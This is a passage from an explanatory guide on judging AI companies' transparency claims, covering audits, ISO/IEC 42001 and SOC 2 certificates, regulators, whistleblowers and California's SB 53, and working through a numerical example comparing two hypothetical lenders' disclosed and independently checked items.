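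Many buyers lacked the expertise to interpret a detailed technical answer, and suppliers rarely gave them a baseline for comparison. Agencies often relied instead on certificates for security or general management as a rough sign that a supplier was competent.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise cities to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and not to rely on it for a technical evaluation. One city privacy specialist described a supplier that answered as well as it could because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues also advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from FactSheets alone.

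This is good advice for a city that can phone the supplier, but not for a resident whose application the software has misread. She can't ask follow-up questions, so a public document has to be specific from the start. The suppliers in the study had also chosen to join a transparency initiative, so others may well disclose less.

### Has anyone independent checked it?

A precise statement can still be false. Readers can look for four kinds of outside evidence:

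| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit | Whether the company did what it promised, in the cases and period the auditor examined | Whether the promise was good enough | Who paid, what did the auditor see, and who could change the report? |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the organisation has a working system for managing AI | That a particular model is accurate, fair or safe | Which parts of the business does it cover? |
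| A regulator's investigation | Facts that the company wanted to keep private | How companies it didn't investigate behave | Did the regulator investigate, or only receive a document? |
| A whistleblower's account | That something happened which the company left out | How often it happened | Which records support it? |

**Audits.** Audits vary in what they cover. If a developer's safety framework promises "appropriate" testing, an auditor in Illinois may be able to confirm only that the developer ran some tests. A bias audit in New York City doesn't cover whether the employer answers complaints. Readers should find out what the auditor examined before giving the company credit.

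The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator may report every number correctly and still tone down a criticism to keep a contract. An audit deserves more weight if the auditor could publish without the company's approval and already had a contract to examine the next model.

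**Certificates.** ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside certifier checks that the organisation has these in place and uses them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Suppose Tarn had such a certificate. The certifier could confirm that Tarn has a rule requiring a model to rank 75 of every 100 pairs correctly, and a procedure for approving exceptions. The certifier wouldn't normally repeat the test. Tarn could release a model that ranked only 68 of every 100 pairs correctly for people with short credit histories, follow its procedure for exceptions, and keep the certificate.

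The organisation also decides which of its activities to have certified. Larkfield could get a certificate for its customer service chatbot and leave out lending, so readers should check the scope. The same applies to SOC 2 reports, which software buyers often ask for. For these reports, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers how the supplier designed the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither type covers whether a model treats applicants fairly. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour or bias.

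**Regulators.** A regulator can often force a company to hand over records, which an auditor can't do. The European Commission and California's attorney general both have this power. But the power only produces evidence when a regulator uses it well, and New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows that a regulator may not. If a company writes "we have filed our framework with the EU's AI Office," readers learn only that the office has a copy.

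**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know about a problem that no outsider would think to ask about. A loan officer could reveal, for example, that Larkfield rechecked only 50 refusals in a busy quarter and copied the rest of the results from the quarter before. One employee may see only part of what happened, so copies of the files make the account much stronger. Readers can't treat a lack of whistleblowers as good news, because staff may be afraid to speak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects, so employees should check whether the law covers their job before relying on it.

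### Whether California's law includes enough checking

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether large developers follow their published frameworks. This is the main objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI. ARI expects the state to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so to act only in fairly serious cases. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required annual independent audits, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank.

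ARI also objects that SB 53 lets a company promise almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. And if a company discovered that a model already in use posed a catastrophic risk, the law wouldn't require it to reduce that risk.

So far, events have mostly supported ARI's prediction about enforcement. The disputes over OpenAI's compliance began when a watchdog read public documents, and the state's lawsuit followed an attack that OpenAI itself had announced, with no routine inspection involved in either case.

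A more favourable view of the law comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a November report by a group of writers under Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. It builds on the "trust but verify" approach that Newsom's academic advisers recommended in 2025. The Carnegie writers agree that the law shouldn't be the last one, and want California to do three more things:

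- strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating AI and assessing companies' practices
- make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research

They also think early decisions about how to apply the law will matter for years. The state has to settle which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports officials should deal with first. A rule on how detailed frameworks must be would partly answer ARI's complaint about empty promises.

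Although they reach different conclusions, ARI and Carnegie both want independent verification. ARI's paper is about whether Congress should copy SB 53 nationwide. It argues that California can amend its law fairly easily, while a weak federal law could stay in place for years. Carnegie's report is about making the best use of the law California already has.

Their most important difference is over access. More and better evaluators would help only if companies gave them access, which SB 53 doesn't require, so a company that expects a bad result can refuse. ARI has the stronger argument on this point. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, similarly argues that voluntary commitments need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

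California has moved some way towards this since ARI wrote its paper. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Lost Coast Outpost reports that he also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful models, and whether it should define an adequate audit. A registry will help buyers find evaluators, but it doesn't give evaluators a right of access to what they need to examine.

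Readers can check the independence of policy reports too. Carnegie discloses that one of its report's writers now works for Anthropic, that another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and that an adviser to the project now works for OpenAI. These moves are a reason to look closely at what Carnegie asks of AI companies, though they don't make the proposals wrong, and Carnegie was right to disclose them.

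### Two firms and two rankings

Firm A and firm B are hypothetical lenders that use AI to decide on loans. A consumer group has a list of 20 items that it thinks every lender should disclose. It counts how many of these items each firm has published, and how many of those an independent party has checked.

| Group of five items | Firm A discloses | Of these, checked | Firm B discloses | Of these, checked |
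|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tests and safeguards | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Complaints and remedies | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 items | 16 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Firm A ranks higher if the group counts everything the firms disclose (80% against 50%), but firm B ranks higher if it counts only checked items (45% against 20%).

Which ranking is more useful depends partly on how much the reader trusts unchecked statements. Suppose every checked statement is true, and each unchecked one has the same chance, *p*, of being true. Firm A has 4 checked statements and 12 unchecked ones, so the reader can expect 4 + 12*p* true statements from it. Firm B has 9 checked and 1 unchecked, so the reader can expect 9 + *p*. The two totals are equal when 11*p* = 5, or when *p* is about 45%.

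| Chance that an unchecked statement is true | True statements from firm A | True statements from firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| 45% | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 13.6 | 9.8 |

A reader who thinks most companies tell the truth will therefore learn more from firm A. But if each unchecked statement has an 80% chance of being true, two or three of firm A's 12 are likely to be false, and the reader doesn't know which ones. How much this matters depends on what the reader plans to do with the statements.

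An insurer pricing cover for each lender should usually prefer firm B, which has independent checks on all four of its statements about tests and safeguards. Firm A has an independent check on only one. The insurer would have to rely on the statements as they stand, and one false statement about safeguards could cost it more than several true ones would save. A small investor who can't question the management is in much the same position.

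A journalist should prefer firm A, because the journalist can investigate the 12 unchecked statements. If firm A writes that a loan officer reviews every complaint within 14 days, the journalist can find 20 people who complained and ask how long their reviews took. A bank that wants to buy one of the firms should also prefer firm A, because it can demand the records behind each statement before it pays.

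An applicant who has just been refused should also prefer firm A, which discloses four of the five items on complaints. Nobody has checked them, but she can test the most important one herself by calling the number. Firm B's nine checked items don't help her, because none covers how to appeal.

The group should publish both counts, along with the list of items, so that readers can look up the ones they need. If it wants a single score, it has to decide how much an unchecked statement is worth compared with a checked one. Firm A wins 10 to 9.5 if an unchecked statement earns half a point, but firm B wins 9.25 to 7 if it earns a quarter. A firm that knew the formula could raise its score by paying for checks on whichever items were cheapest to check, so the group should also name the items that nobody has checked.
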